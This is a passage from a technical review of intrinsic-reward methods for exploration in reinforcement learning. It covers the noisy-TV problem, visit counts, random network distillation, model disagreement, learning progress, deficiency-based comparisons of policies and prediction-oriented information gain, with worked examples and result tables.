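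Metoyer (2026) observes in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that there is also no limit on the reward an agent can get from the television. Metoyer's tests of a different, capped reward suggest that a cap may not be enough. Agents earned this reward by satisfying artificial needs while they fetched a key and opened a door to reach a goal. When a button that reset the needs was available, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. In calculations on sampled layouts, solving the task always earned more reward than any policy that didn't solve it. The cap therefore removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the learning algorithm still usually failed to learn it.

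### Visit counts and random networks

A visit count ignores how unpredictable a state is. A common bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits so far, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Caron and colleagues describe earlier work that interprets such counts as the information gain of an agent learning how often each observation occurs. Learning these frequencies is different from learning how the environment responds to actions. Counts are a good substitute for information about the dynamics if every state has about the same amount to teach and visiting one state reveals nothing about the others.

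An agent with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so counting how often it has seen each image is of little use. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a substitute for counts that extends to similar images. One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for each observation, and the agent's reward is the second network's error. The error is usually large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the agent sees more like them. With this reward, an agent beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game famous for being hard to explore. Burda and colleagues believed their method was the first to do so without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

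Random network distillation removes one source of irreducible error, because the first network always gives the same output for the same image. The agent no longer has to predict what happens next, so random transitions between familiar states don't increase the bonus. But a television showing fresh static still produces a new image every time, so the method depends on the observations themselves being free of noise. The size of the bonus is also hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalised distance, and how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on how the second network learns.

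### Disagreement between models

An agent can also train several models on the same experience and reward itself for going where they disagree. The calculation is the same as for disagreement between skill decoders, except that the models predict the next state instead of the label.

Caron and colleagues show that this disagreement equals the expected information gain if the models are a fair sample of everything the agent still considers possible. The agent can also calculate it before acting, which solves the planning problem. But a handful of neural networks is only an approximate sample. If they all make the same mistake, the bonus is zero even though the agent still has something to learn. Training and running several models also takes more computation.

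They also prove that exact information gain fades to zero as the agent gathers data. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, a prior that doesn't rule out the truth, and data that can tell the truth apart from the alternatives. For one type of Gaussian process, the guaranteed rate after $n$ observations is

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the model and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the dynamics are. With $\alpha = 2$ and two inputs, halving this figure takes 8 times as much data, and with eight inputs it takes 64 times as much. A fading bonus has the advantage that it eventually stops distorting the agent's task. It doesn't show that the agent explored well, since a bonus of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition.

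Caron and colleagues tested disagreement on another noisy version of Mountain Car. In one variant the noise was the same everywhere, and in the other it was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. In both variants, the models' disagreement fell towards zero as they learned, while prediction error and expected surprise levelled off well above zero. Agents that planned with the learned models then had 1,000 steps to get the car to its goal. With uneven noise, agents rewarded for disagreement succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for those rewarded for expected surprise.

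With constant noise, the scores were 17 and 10. In theory the two rewards should then rank actions identically, so the remaining difference probably comes from errors in the learned models. Planning also mattered, since agents that learned only from past rewards never reached the goal within 1,000 steps under constant noise with either bonus.

### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's second proposal, to reward *learning progress*, needs only one model. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shift from rewarding what surprises an agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. By that standard, they argue, current agents built on language models don't explore curiously, because sampling more varied answers doesn't improve any model of the environment. They also criticise a training method that gives language models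 a bonus for answers to which the models assign low probability. Such a bonus rewards unlikely wording, which can have little to do with what the model has learned about the world.

Progress is difficult to measure from one step to the next. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, and after each toss moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards the result. The first toss is heads, so the prediction rises to 60% and the error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The next toss is tails, so the prediction drops to 48% and the error on that toss falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The agent is rewarded for both reductions in error, although it has learned nothing about the coin.

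Learning Progress Monitoring, the method Hou and colleagues propose, avoids this by testing the model on observations it hasn't trained on yet. A second network learns the usual size of the errors that the previous version of the model made in each situation. The reward is that usual error minus the current version's error on the new observation, with both errors on a logarithmic scale. For the coin, the two errors are about the same on average, so the reward averages roughly zero. The logarithm also helps with the poster and the dial, because halving a large error earns no more than halving a small one.

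Under simplifying assumptions that include normally distributed noise, Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but, as with empowerment, a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means a larger information gain.

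In the simplest test, one handwritten digit always led to the same image and another led to a random one. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* proposes a different fix, in which the model also predicts how noisy each outcome will be and the agent subtracts this predicted noise from the prediction error. With this method, the rewards took about 400 steps to fall to zero. Until then, they differed between the two digits, which could have attracted an agent to the random one.

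The Mountain Car test compared more methods. The table gives the average share of the 100 combinations that agents visited over five runs.

| Reward | Without the noise action | With the noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
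| Error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced Learning Progress Monitoring's performance the least, but with noise it beat disagreement by less than the variation between its own runs. Without noise, disagreement did clearly better. Results were similar in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing still brought up random photographs (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states already visited in the same episode reached slightly more. Coverage is only a proxy for knowledge, since an agent can pass through a place without learning much about it.

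### When random movement does better

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured knowledge directly, as the accuracy of the agent's model on the learnable part of the world. Their reward comes from adding up the reductions in error over all of training. If the error on some observation falls from 6 to 4 and later to 1, the reductions add up to 5, the first error minus the last. The reward for a visit is therefore the current error minus the error that will remain when training ends. Schmidhuber's original reward is the special case in which the final error is zero, as in a deterministic world that the model can represent.

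Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each visit, the model trains on what the agent saw, and the critic learns to predict the remaining error. This is easier than predicting the observation itself, because the critic only has to learn how unpredictable the static is. In a test, the critic's estimate for noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 of 35,000 steps.

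The test world was an open grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border. The table shows the model's error on the left half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent there near the end of training. A model that predicts 50% for every pixel has an error of 7.07.

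| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

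With four of the older rewards, the agent learned less than it would have by moving at random. The agents rewarded for prediction error got stuck permanently in the noisy half and learned essentially nothing. Random network distillation failed in the same way when it received the pixels, but did slightly better than random movement when it received the agent's position, which contains no noise.

The task favored random movement, as Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge. The grid had no obstacles and the learnable half was right next to the start, so an agent moving randomly soon reached it. In a maze with a long route to the learnable part, it would rarely get there. The experiment shows that these rewards can do harm, but it doesn't show that they are generally worse than no reward.

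Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's high error to the time it wasted on noisy cells, but it spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did and still ended with more than twice the error. Their explanation also fits poorly with the result for a simpler critic, which kept a separate estimate for each cell. Its agent spent only 32% of the late steps in the learnable half, yet the final error was 1.91. The order of visits may matter as well, because the model trains only on the cell the agent has just visited and could forget others.

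The critic also has a weakness that such a small world would hardly reveal. It learns from the error that remains just after an update, so a pattern that takes thousands of updates to learn can look like noise at first. Bhaskara and Wang also note that its estimate includes any error that the particular model can never remove. They see this as an efficient use of a limited model, since the agent spends its time on what the model can learn. But it is a problem if the target is knowledge of the environment, because the agent will avoid the places where it needs a better model.

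## Exact information gain and the evidence an agent collects

Prediction error and visit counts are popular because information gain is hard to calculate. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies an agent that can calculate any intrinsic reward exactly and always finds the policy that earns the most of it. This agent has no estimation gap, so any failure comes from the definition of the reward. The preprint mainly contains proofs about small invented environments, and its one numerical study trains no agents. AI systems contributed throughout the work and wrote versions of the proofs that a computer can check. Such a check confirms the mathematics, but not that a reward formula matches the published method it is meant to represent.

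### Comparing the histories of two policies

To judge these rewards by a separate measure of evidence, Viteri and colleagues compare policies by their *histories*, the records of actions taken and observations received. A *world* is one possible way for the environment to respond to actions, and the agent does not know which world it is in. Roughly, one policy explores at least as well as another if its history is enough to work out what the other policy would have seen, whichever world the agent is in.

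Suppose one sensor always reports correctly whether a tank is full, and a second sensor is right 90% of the time. Anyone with the first sensor's reading can imitate the second by reversing the reading one time in ten. No one can imitate the first sensor using only the second's reading, because even the best attempt, copying that reading, is wrong 10% of the time.

The size of this unavoidable error is the *deficiency*. Let $E_w$ be the probabilities of the first policy's possible histories in world $w$, and $F_w$ those of the second policy's. A conversion rule $G$ turns each history of the first kind into one of the second. It may use random numbers, but it must work without knowing $w$. The deficiency is then

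$$\delta(E,F) = \inf_G\, \sup_w\, \mathrm{TV}\big(G E_w,\, F_w\big)$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The deficiency is therefore the error of the best conversion rule in the world where that rule does worst. In the example, the deficiency is 0 from the perfect sensor to the noisy one and 0.1 in the other direction.

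Deficiency also limits how much an agent can lose by using the imitation instead of the real evidence. If the agent chooses among a few options with payoffs between 0 and 1, its best expected payoff falls by at most the deficiency.

Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if, for any number of steps $n$, it can reproduce the other policy's first $n$ steps to any desired accuracy, given enough time. If the reverse is not also true, the policy *strictly dominates* the other. A policy that explores at least as well as every other is *completely exploring*.

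### The alarm

The main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns its display off. In play mode, the machine gives no report but leaves the display on, and the agent can press either of two buttons. The button determines the digit on the display, and a fair coin toss determines its colour. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and knows from the start how the display works.

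Inspection is completely exploring. The inspecting agent's history contains the report and every alarm signal so far. It lacks only the digits and colours that play mode would have shown, which anyone can generate from the known rule and coin tosses.

An agent that plays cannot reproduce the report. Suppose it has heard no alarm for 1,000 steps. Its history has the same probability whether the alarm never rings or rings later, so a conversion rule must give the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, in both cases. If the rule reports "will ring" with probability $p$, its error is $p$ if the alarm never rings and $1-p$ if it rings later. The larger of these errors is at least 1/2, and tossing a coin achieves exactly 1/2. Waiting longer does not help, because the alarm could still ring later. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, the deficiency is $(1-s)/2$.

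### Rewards that lead an agent to play

Viteri and colleagues gave the agent a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has received the same signal before. A blank display and a silent alarm count as the same signal, so an agent that inspects receives that signal almost every time. Its bonuses over 64 steps add up to at most 16.4, compared with about 23 for an agent that keeps pressing the button for the rarer digit. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest total bonus skips inspection.

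Maximising surprise leads to the same choice. The first observation has an expected surprise of 2 bits in both modes, because the report comes in a random colour and play mode opens with a random signal. Afterwards, the random colours add 1 bit of surprise each time the display changes, while the blank display adds none. Every policy that maximises surprise therefore skips inspection, however heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

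Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the agent's last action can determine the digit on the display, and 0 in inspection mode. An agent that maximises its average empowerment therefore always plays. This does give it more control, so empowerment works as a measure of control and fails only as a guide to exploration.

DIAYN, the skill-learning method described earlier, needed a separate example because it scores states. From the start state, the agent can move to one of two labelled states or read, which takes it to a state that reveals an unknown bit. It can never leave the state it reaches. The agent has two equally likely skills, and DIAYN's reward is highest when the final state always identifies the skill, which means at most one skill can ever read. The agent therefore reads in at most half of runs, which leaves a deficiency of at least 1/4. A pair of skills that never reads can also earn the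 highest reward, and its deficiency is 1/2.

Rewarding an agent for spreading its time evenly over states can also discourage it from gathering information. In another example, a test sends the agent to one of two states depending on an unknown bit, while a random move sends it to either state with equal probability. The random move spreads the agent's visits more evenly across runs, so the agent with the highest score never takes the test.

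The result for learning progress is weaker. In this example, one button reveals which of two worlds is real, the other gives a random bit, and the machine repeats the first result forever. The reward is the improvement in a program that compresses the agent's history. If the designer chooses that program without knowing which button is informative, the average reward for pressing either button cannot depend on which one that is. For at least one arrangement of the buttons, some policy with the highest reward therefore presses the useless one. However, other policies may tie with it, and a designer who knew the arrangement might be able to choose a compression program that avoids the problem.

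### Three bits can earn more than four

Even rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs can favour weaker evidence. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined two such rewards in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. Let $q$ be the probability the agent assigns to a world before an observation and $p$ the probability it assigns afterwards. The *absolute* reward sums $|p-q|$ over all worlds, and the *Hellinger* reward sums $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$. Viteri and colleagues compare these with information gain and with the *Brier* reward, which sums $(p-q)^2$.

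Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four bits. The agent can either learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

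When the agent learns all four bits at once, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other worlds together lose the same amount, so the absolute reward is 15/8. When the agent learns a single bit, the probabilities of half the remaining worlds drop to zero and those of the rest double, for a total change of 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns 3.

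The absolute reward gives at most 2 for a single change of belief, however much the agent learns from it, so the agent gets more reward by learning in small steps. Information gain avoids this problem because the gains from all the steps add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, whatever the path. The Brier reward also depends, on average, only on the starting and final beliefs.

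Agents that maximise the absolute or Hellinger reward choose the three bits, and their deficiency is 1/2 because they can only guess the fourth. In the alarm example, both rewards lead the agent to inspect, so a designer who tested them only there would have seen no problem.

### When total information gain cannot tell policies apart

Information gain has its own problem in the alarm example. Without discounting, every policy has the same total information gain, including policies that always play. Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at its first opportunity, 1/8 that it rings at its second, and so on, so the agent starts with exactly 2 bits of uncertainty. After the alarm's first opportunity to ring, an inspecting agent has gained 1.5 bits on average and a playing agent 0.81. But the playing agent keeps listening, and both averages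 approach 2 bits.

Any discounting breaks the tie in favour of inspection, because the inspecting agent gets its information sooner. A fixed deadline does the same.

How much the tie matters depends on how much one trusts the prior. After the alarm has had ten chances to ring without ringing, the playing agent is 99.9% sure that it never will. The agent's average error in answering the startup question shrinks towards zero, so by that standard playing only delays its answer. The deficiency stays at 1/2 only because it measures error in the worst world, and a later alarm is always possible.

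This objection also applies to the count, surprise and empowerment results, because those agents hear the alarm too. But a small change to the machine would remove it. If the startup report concerned a hidden switch that had no other effect, an agent that played would never learn the switch's position. It would still collect all the rewards from the display, so all three rewards would lead it to play. It would then have a 50% chance of guessing wrong on average, not only in the worst world.

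### A guarantee for finitely many worlds

Information gain does have a guarantee when the number of possible worlds is finite. Let $\beta_t$ be the agent's beliefs after $t$ steps, that is, its probability for each world. Let $\Psi$ be a score for those beliefs that is continuous and *strictly convex*, which means that the average score of two different sets of beliefs is always higher than the score of their average. Uncertain beliefs therefore score lower than the more definite beliefs they average. An agent's total reward is the expected rise in the score:

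$$J(\pi) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\beta_t)\big] - \Psi(\beta_0)$$

With $\Psi(\beta)=\sum_w \beta(w)\log_2\beta(w)$ this is total information gain, and with $\Psi(\beta)=\sum_w \beta(w)^2$ it is the total Brier reward.

Viteri and colleagues prove that if every world has a positive prior probability, and actions and observations are finite, a policy earns more reward than any policy it strictly dominates. If a completely exploring policy is available, the policies with the highest reward are exactly the completely exploring ones.

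The proof has two steps. First, if discarding some evidence barely lowers the score, the agent can reconstruct that evidence with a small average error. Second, a small average error implies a small error in every world, because the worst error is at most the average divided by the smallest prior probability. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any of them.

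The second step fails for the alarm because there is no smallest prior probability. An alarm that rings at its 21st opportunity already has a prior of about one in four million, and a conversion rule can be badly wrong about such unlikely worlds while its average error barely changes.

Viteri and colleagues extend the guarantee to some infinite sets of worlds. The main extra condition is that any sequence of worlds in the set must contain worlds that get closer and closer to some world in the set. The alarm example fails this condition. Worlds in which the alarm rings later and later approach one in which the report reads "will ring" but the alarm never rings, and that world is not in the set. If the agent gave some probability to a faulty report, the condition would hold. Listening forever would then no longer reveal what the report read, and inspection would have a higher total information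 gain than playing.

The theorem does not cover discounted rewards. Suppose an agent can learn one bit now, or wait ten steps and learn that bit and another. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the two later bits together are worth only 0.70 bits now, so the agent takes the single bit. Discounting helped information gain in the alarm example, but here it leads the agent to choose the weaker evidence.

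### A score built from the errors themselves

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, finite or infinite. It uses a list of experiments the agent could have run from the start, long enough to include a close match for every possible one. Let $\ell_j(\pi)$ be the error that remains when policy $\pi$ has had unlimited time to reproduce experiment $j$. The score subtracts a weighted sum of these errors from 1:

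$$J_w(\pi) = 1 - \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi)$$

The weights $w_j$ are positive and add up to 1. A policy that strictly dominates another makes at least one error smaller and none larger, so it always scores higher.

Sometimes no policy explores completely. Suppose the agent can read only one of two unknown bits. If it reads the first with probability $s$, its error is $(1-s)/2$ on the first bit and $s/2$ on the second. No choice of $s$ dominates any other, so which bit the agent reads depends on the weights.

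There is also no algorithm that can calculate the score for every policy. Suppose an agent can wait or reveal a hidden bit. Its policy is to run some computer program in the background, wait while the program runs, and reveal the bit if the program ever stops. The score is high if the program eventually stops and low if it never does, so calculating the score accurately enough would show whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. The same argument applies to undiscounted information gain in this example, so the problem is not specific to the new score. There could still be a good algorithm for a restricted set of policies.

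A numerical study calculated three-step policies for 22 small sets of four or eight worlds. The new objective minimised the average error in reproducing all 128 possible three-step plans. The study then tested each policy on the hardest of the 32,768 four-step plans. The new objective did better than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. This is mild evidence at best, because the objective minimises nearly the same kind of error that the test measures.

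Another version minimised the largest error over the three-step plans, while keeping the Brier reward at least as high as under the average-error policy. It beat that policy in 15 sets, tied in one and lost in six, so how an objective combines the errors seems to matter a lot. In 21 of these 22 comparisons, neither policy could fully reproduce the other's evidence, so the winner mostly reflected a different trade-off.

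A fifth step helped the new objectives more than it helped the Brier reward. Viteri and colleagues picked six reference policies for each set and counted the sets in which an agent could reproduce all six with errors of at most 0.02. With four steps, the count was 6 sets under the Brier reward and 4 under each of the two new objectives. With five steps, it was 10 under the Brier reward, 14 under the average-error objective and 16 under the largest-error objective.

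An earlier benchmark used ten sets of worlds and measured how accurately an agent could answer yes-or-no questions about which world was real. In the main comparison, an objective based on 16 plans tied with the Brier reward five times and lost five times, and it failed the success criterion that Viteri and colleagues had set in advance. They also designed the 22-set analysis after looking at the cases. So far, there is little reason to prefer the new score to information gain in practice.

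### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) introduced an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledges that this agent works only in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, it may get stuck watching a source of random noise, such as a noisy television.

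*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes another way for a reward based on surprise to fail, in environments that may stop responding. One action ends the interaction 90% of the time but otherwise reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. The other ends it half the time and otherwise gives the same observation in both worlds. If the agent does not rescale the probabilities of the remaining observations to add up to 1, it calculates 0.43 bits of entropy for the informative action and 0.5 for the useless one, so it prefers the useless one.

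In 2013, Orseau and colleagues replaced surprise with information gain. They proved that the new agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent that seeks reward generally learns only how well its own policy performs.

This guarantee is consistent with the alarm and four-bit examples because its predictions start from the history the agent has already reached. After an agent has chosen the three bits, nothing it can do will reveal the fourth, so it can predict every remaining observation perfectly without knowing that bit. Viteri and colleagues start the comparison at the beginning, so they count opportunities the agent has already lost. They also require a small error in all worlds at once, whereas the older guarantee lets the agent learn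 more slowly in some worlds than in others.

An agent that only seeks knowledge has no reason to use it. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp, an agent that normally pursues an outside reward but switches to seeking information when the amount it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. Under suitable conditions, its average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero. This is not generally true of an agent that only follows its current beliefs about reward. These agents are theoretical models, and no real computer could run them in full.

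### Evidence that nobody needs

The comparison by Viteri and colleagues counts any difference between worlds, however trivial. In their example, an agent can read only one of two bits. Suppose one bit is whether a bridge will hold and the other is the colour of its first coat of paint. If the two readings have equal weight, the agent gets the same score for learning either. An agent that learns everything useful about the bridge is strictly dominated by one that also learns the colour.

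This makes sense when nobody knows what the agent will have to decide. For any decision, the dominating policy's evidence can support a choice at least as good as one based on the dominated policy's evidence, or arbitrarily close to as good. A designer who knows the decisions can give more weight to experiments relevant to them, but the score then depends on the designer's goals, as empowerment did when the designer chose which variables counted.

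The comparison also leaves out time and control. It ranks a policy that takes a million steps to collect some evidence equal to one that collects the same evidence in ten. An inspecting agent can work out what the display would have shown, but it can no longer change the display, so playing would have been the better choice if its next task is to show a particular digit.

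## Information about the wrong quantity or from the wrong model

People usually collect data for a purpose, such as making a forecast or choosing a treatment. Information gain can serve that purpose badly even when it is calculated exactly. How well it does so depends on which unknown the formula contains, how many steps ahead the agent plans and which model the agent uses.

### Parameters that do not affect the forecast

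Suppose a shop wants to forecast demand in its own town and can order surveys in any of 1,000 towns. It knows its own town fairly well, so its uncertainty about average demand has a variance of 1 there and 4 in each of the other towns. Every survey has a random error with variance 1, and demand in one town is unrelated to demand in another. A survey at home gives $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits of information, and a survey elsewhere gives $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 5 = 1.16$ bits.

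An agent that maximises *parameter information gain*, the information about all the model's parameters together, therefore surveys the other 999 towns before its own. Those surveys provide about 1,160 bits but leave its forecast for the shop exactly as uncertain as at the start, whereas one survey of its own town would have halved the variance.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, prove that an agent can gain any amount of information about its model's parameters and still learn almost nothing about the predictions it needs to make. In their example, the agent uses a Gaussian process to learn a smooth curve, but only needs to predict the curve's values between 0 and 1. It measures the curve at $M$, $2M$ and so on up to $M^2$. With $M = 100$, the points are so far apart that each measurement gives half a bit of information about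 the curve, for a total of 50 bits. But the nearest measurement is at 100, where the curve's height is practically unrelated to its height between 0 and 1. As $M$ grows, the information gained about the parameters, which here are the curve itself, goes to infinity and the information about the predictions goes to zero.

They propose measuring *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG) instead. If $y$ is the result of a measurement at $x$, and $y_*$ is the result at a point $x_*$ drawn at random from those the agent will have to predict, then

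$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y; y_*)\big]$$

For the shop, a survey at home gives 0.21 bits about the result of another survey there, and a survey elsewhere gives none. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay in 1992. It also examines a variant that starts from parameter information gain and subtracts whatever would still be unknown after the agent had seen the answers to all the test questions.

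Bickford Smith and colleagues compared predictive information gain with parameter information gain in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label for it. Predictive information gain led to more accurate models across a range of datasets. Its advantage was largest when many of the available examples were irrelevant to the task, but it remained when all of them came from the same source as the test examples. In one experiment, when they enlarged the pool of examples, the model trained with parameter information gain became less accurate, because a bigger pool contains more unusual examples and the algorithm picked them. They also cite earlier work on answering questions about images, in which parameter information gain did no better than random selection until the researchers had removed a substantial amount of the data.

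This method requires somebody to specify what the agent will need to predict, though an unlabeled sample of typical inputs is enough. The calculation can also take little compute. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses a version for Gaussian processes, in which the drop in predictive uncertainty doesn't depend on the measured value, so the agent can calculate it before measuring.

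### Information about the best action

Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. A shop that would stock umbrellas at any plausible level of demand gains nothing from a more accurate forecast of umbrella sales. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, therefore treat the identity of the best action as the unknown. Their agent picks the action with the lowest value of

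$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{expected information gain about which action is best}}$$

where the regret is the reward lost by not taking the best action.

Suppose an agent faces a machine with ten levers. One of the first eight pays 1 each time it is pulled, and the agent considers each of the eight equally likely to be the paying lever. The ninth pays nothing but displays the number of the paying lever. The tenth pays nothing and displays a 20-bit serial number unrelated to the payments.

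| Lever | Expected regret | Parameter information gain | Information about the best lever | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the first eight | 0.875 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits | 1.41 |
| Ninth | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.33 |
| Tenth | 1 | 20 bits | 0 | infinite |

Russo and Van Roy's agent, which uses information-directed sampling, pulls the ninth lever once and the paying lever from then on. An agent that maximises parameter information gain pulls the tenth lever first. This wastes only one pull here, but the agent would waste a thousand on a machine with a thousand unrelated serial numbers. Information-directed sampling avoids this only because it uses a reward, so a designer who can't yet say what the agent will have to do can't use it.

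### When one step at a time is enough

Most of these methods are greedy. They pick the test with the highest expected gain now and ignore what it might make possible later. Greedy choice works well if tests have diminishing returns. The technical condition is *adaptive submodularity*, which requires that the expected benefit of a test never rises as the agent sees the results of other tests.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) report a guarantee for greedy testing in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. If the agent wants to identify one hypothesis and test results are free of noise, choosing each test to maximize expected information gain takes on average at most $\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many tests as the best possible plan. Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is 7.9. Finding a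 plan with a substantially better guarantee is computationally intractable in general.

The guarantee no longer holds when the agent needs only part of the answer. In an example equivalent to one of theirs, exactly one of a machine's 1,000 parts is faulty, and a mechanic wants to know whether it is the fuse. A single test of the fuse would settle this. But all 1,000 tests are equally informative about which part is faulty, so a greedy agent may leave the fuse until last and need about 500 tests on average. If the fuse is slightly less likely to be faulty than the other parts, the agent will always leave it until last.

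Calculating the information gain about the mechanic's question makes the greedy agent test the fuse first, but information about such a question doesn't always have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent wants to know whether two switches are in the same position, and each is equally likely to be up or down. Looking at one switch gives no information about whether they match, but looking at the second then gives a full bit. The agent can also ask passers-by whether the switches match. Each is right 60% of the time, which gives 0.03 bits per answer. A greedy agent always asks the passers-by, because looking at just one switch gives it no information. It needs about 59 answers on average to be 99% sure, whereas looking at both switches would take two steps. Golovin and colleagues prove that with $n$ hypotheses, this kind of greedy choice can require more tests than the optimum by a factor of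 order $n/\log n$.

Their algorithm, EC², links every two hypotheses that imply different answers to the question, and weights each link by the product of the two probabilities. A test cuts a link when it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and EC² picks the test expected to cut the most weight. Looking at the first switch cuts three of the four links, so EC² gives it a high score. This score does have diminishing returns, and the number of tests is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times the optimum, or 14.8 times for 1,000 equally likely hypotheses. In experiments to distinguish economic theories of how people take risks, a faster approximation of EC² usually did better than information gain.

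Noise can still affect EC², which treats each possible pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis. If the agent could also toss a fair coin, the toss would cut three quarters of the weight, as much as looking at the first switch would. The guarantee still holds, but only because each possible toss halves $p_{\min}$, which weakens the guarantee.

How much noise matters depends partly on whether repeating a test helps. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) describes earlier guarantees for greedy choice when the errors are independent each time a test is repeated. *Persistent* noise, where repeating a test always gives the same wrong answer, is harder to handle. In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) found that greedy information gain can still come close to the optimum under persistent noise if the possible results remain distinct enough. If the noise makes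 them too similar, the greedy agent may fail to pick informative tests. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) takes a related approach with another greedy algorithm, comparing the gain from one of its steps with the gain from several steps of the best plan.

All these results assume that every test stays available. An agent that moves through a building may have to walk down ten metres of empty corridor to reach a room full of evidence, and a greedy agent has no reason to take the first step. A greedy agent can also make some tests permanently unavailable, like the agent that learned three bits and could never learn the fourth.

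### Using the same likelihood twice

So far we have assumed that the agent's model is correct. A model's *likelihood* gives the probability of each measurement for each possible value of the unknown. The agent uses it to predict how informative a measurement will be, and again to update its beliefs after taking the measurement. Under *misspecification*, when no setting of the model's parameters matches the real environment, a single error can therefore distort both which data the agent collects and what it concludes from them.

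Suppose an agent wants to estimate a quantity with a prior variance of 1 and can take one reading from either of two instruments. The agent's model has the correct noise level for instrument B, but instrument A is damaged and much noisier than the model specifies.

| | Instrument A | Instrument B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance in the model | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Real noise variance | 2 | 0.5 |
| Calculated information gain | 1.73 bits | 0.79 bits |
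| Squared error the agent expects | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Real average squared error | 1.66 | 0.33 |

The agent picks A and ends up with an error larger than 1, the error it would have had without measuring anything. By its own calculation, it has gained the full 1.73 bits. Correcting only the update, so that the agent gives A's reading the correct weight, lowers the error to 0.67. That is still twice the error from B, because the agent has used its one reading on the wrong instrument.

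### A model with the wrong shape

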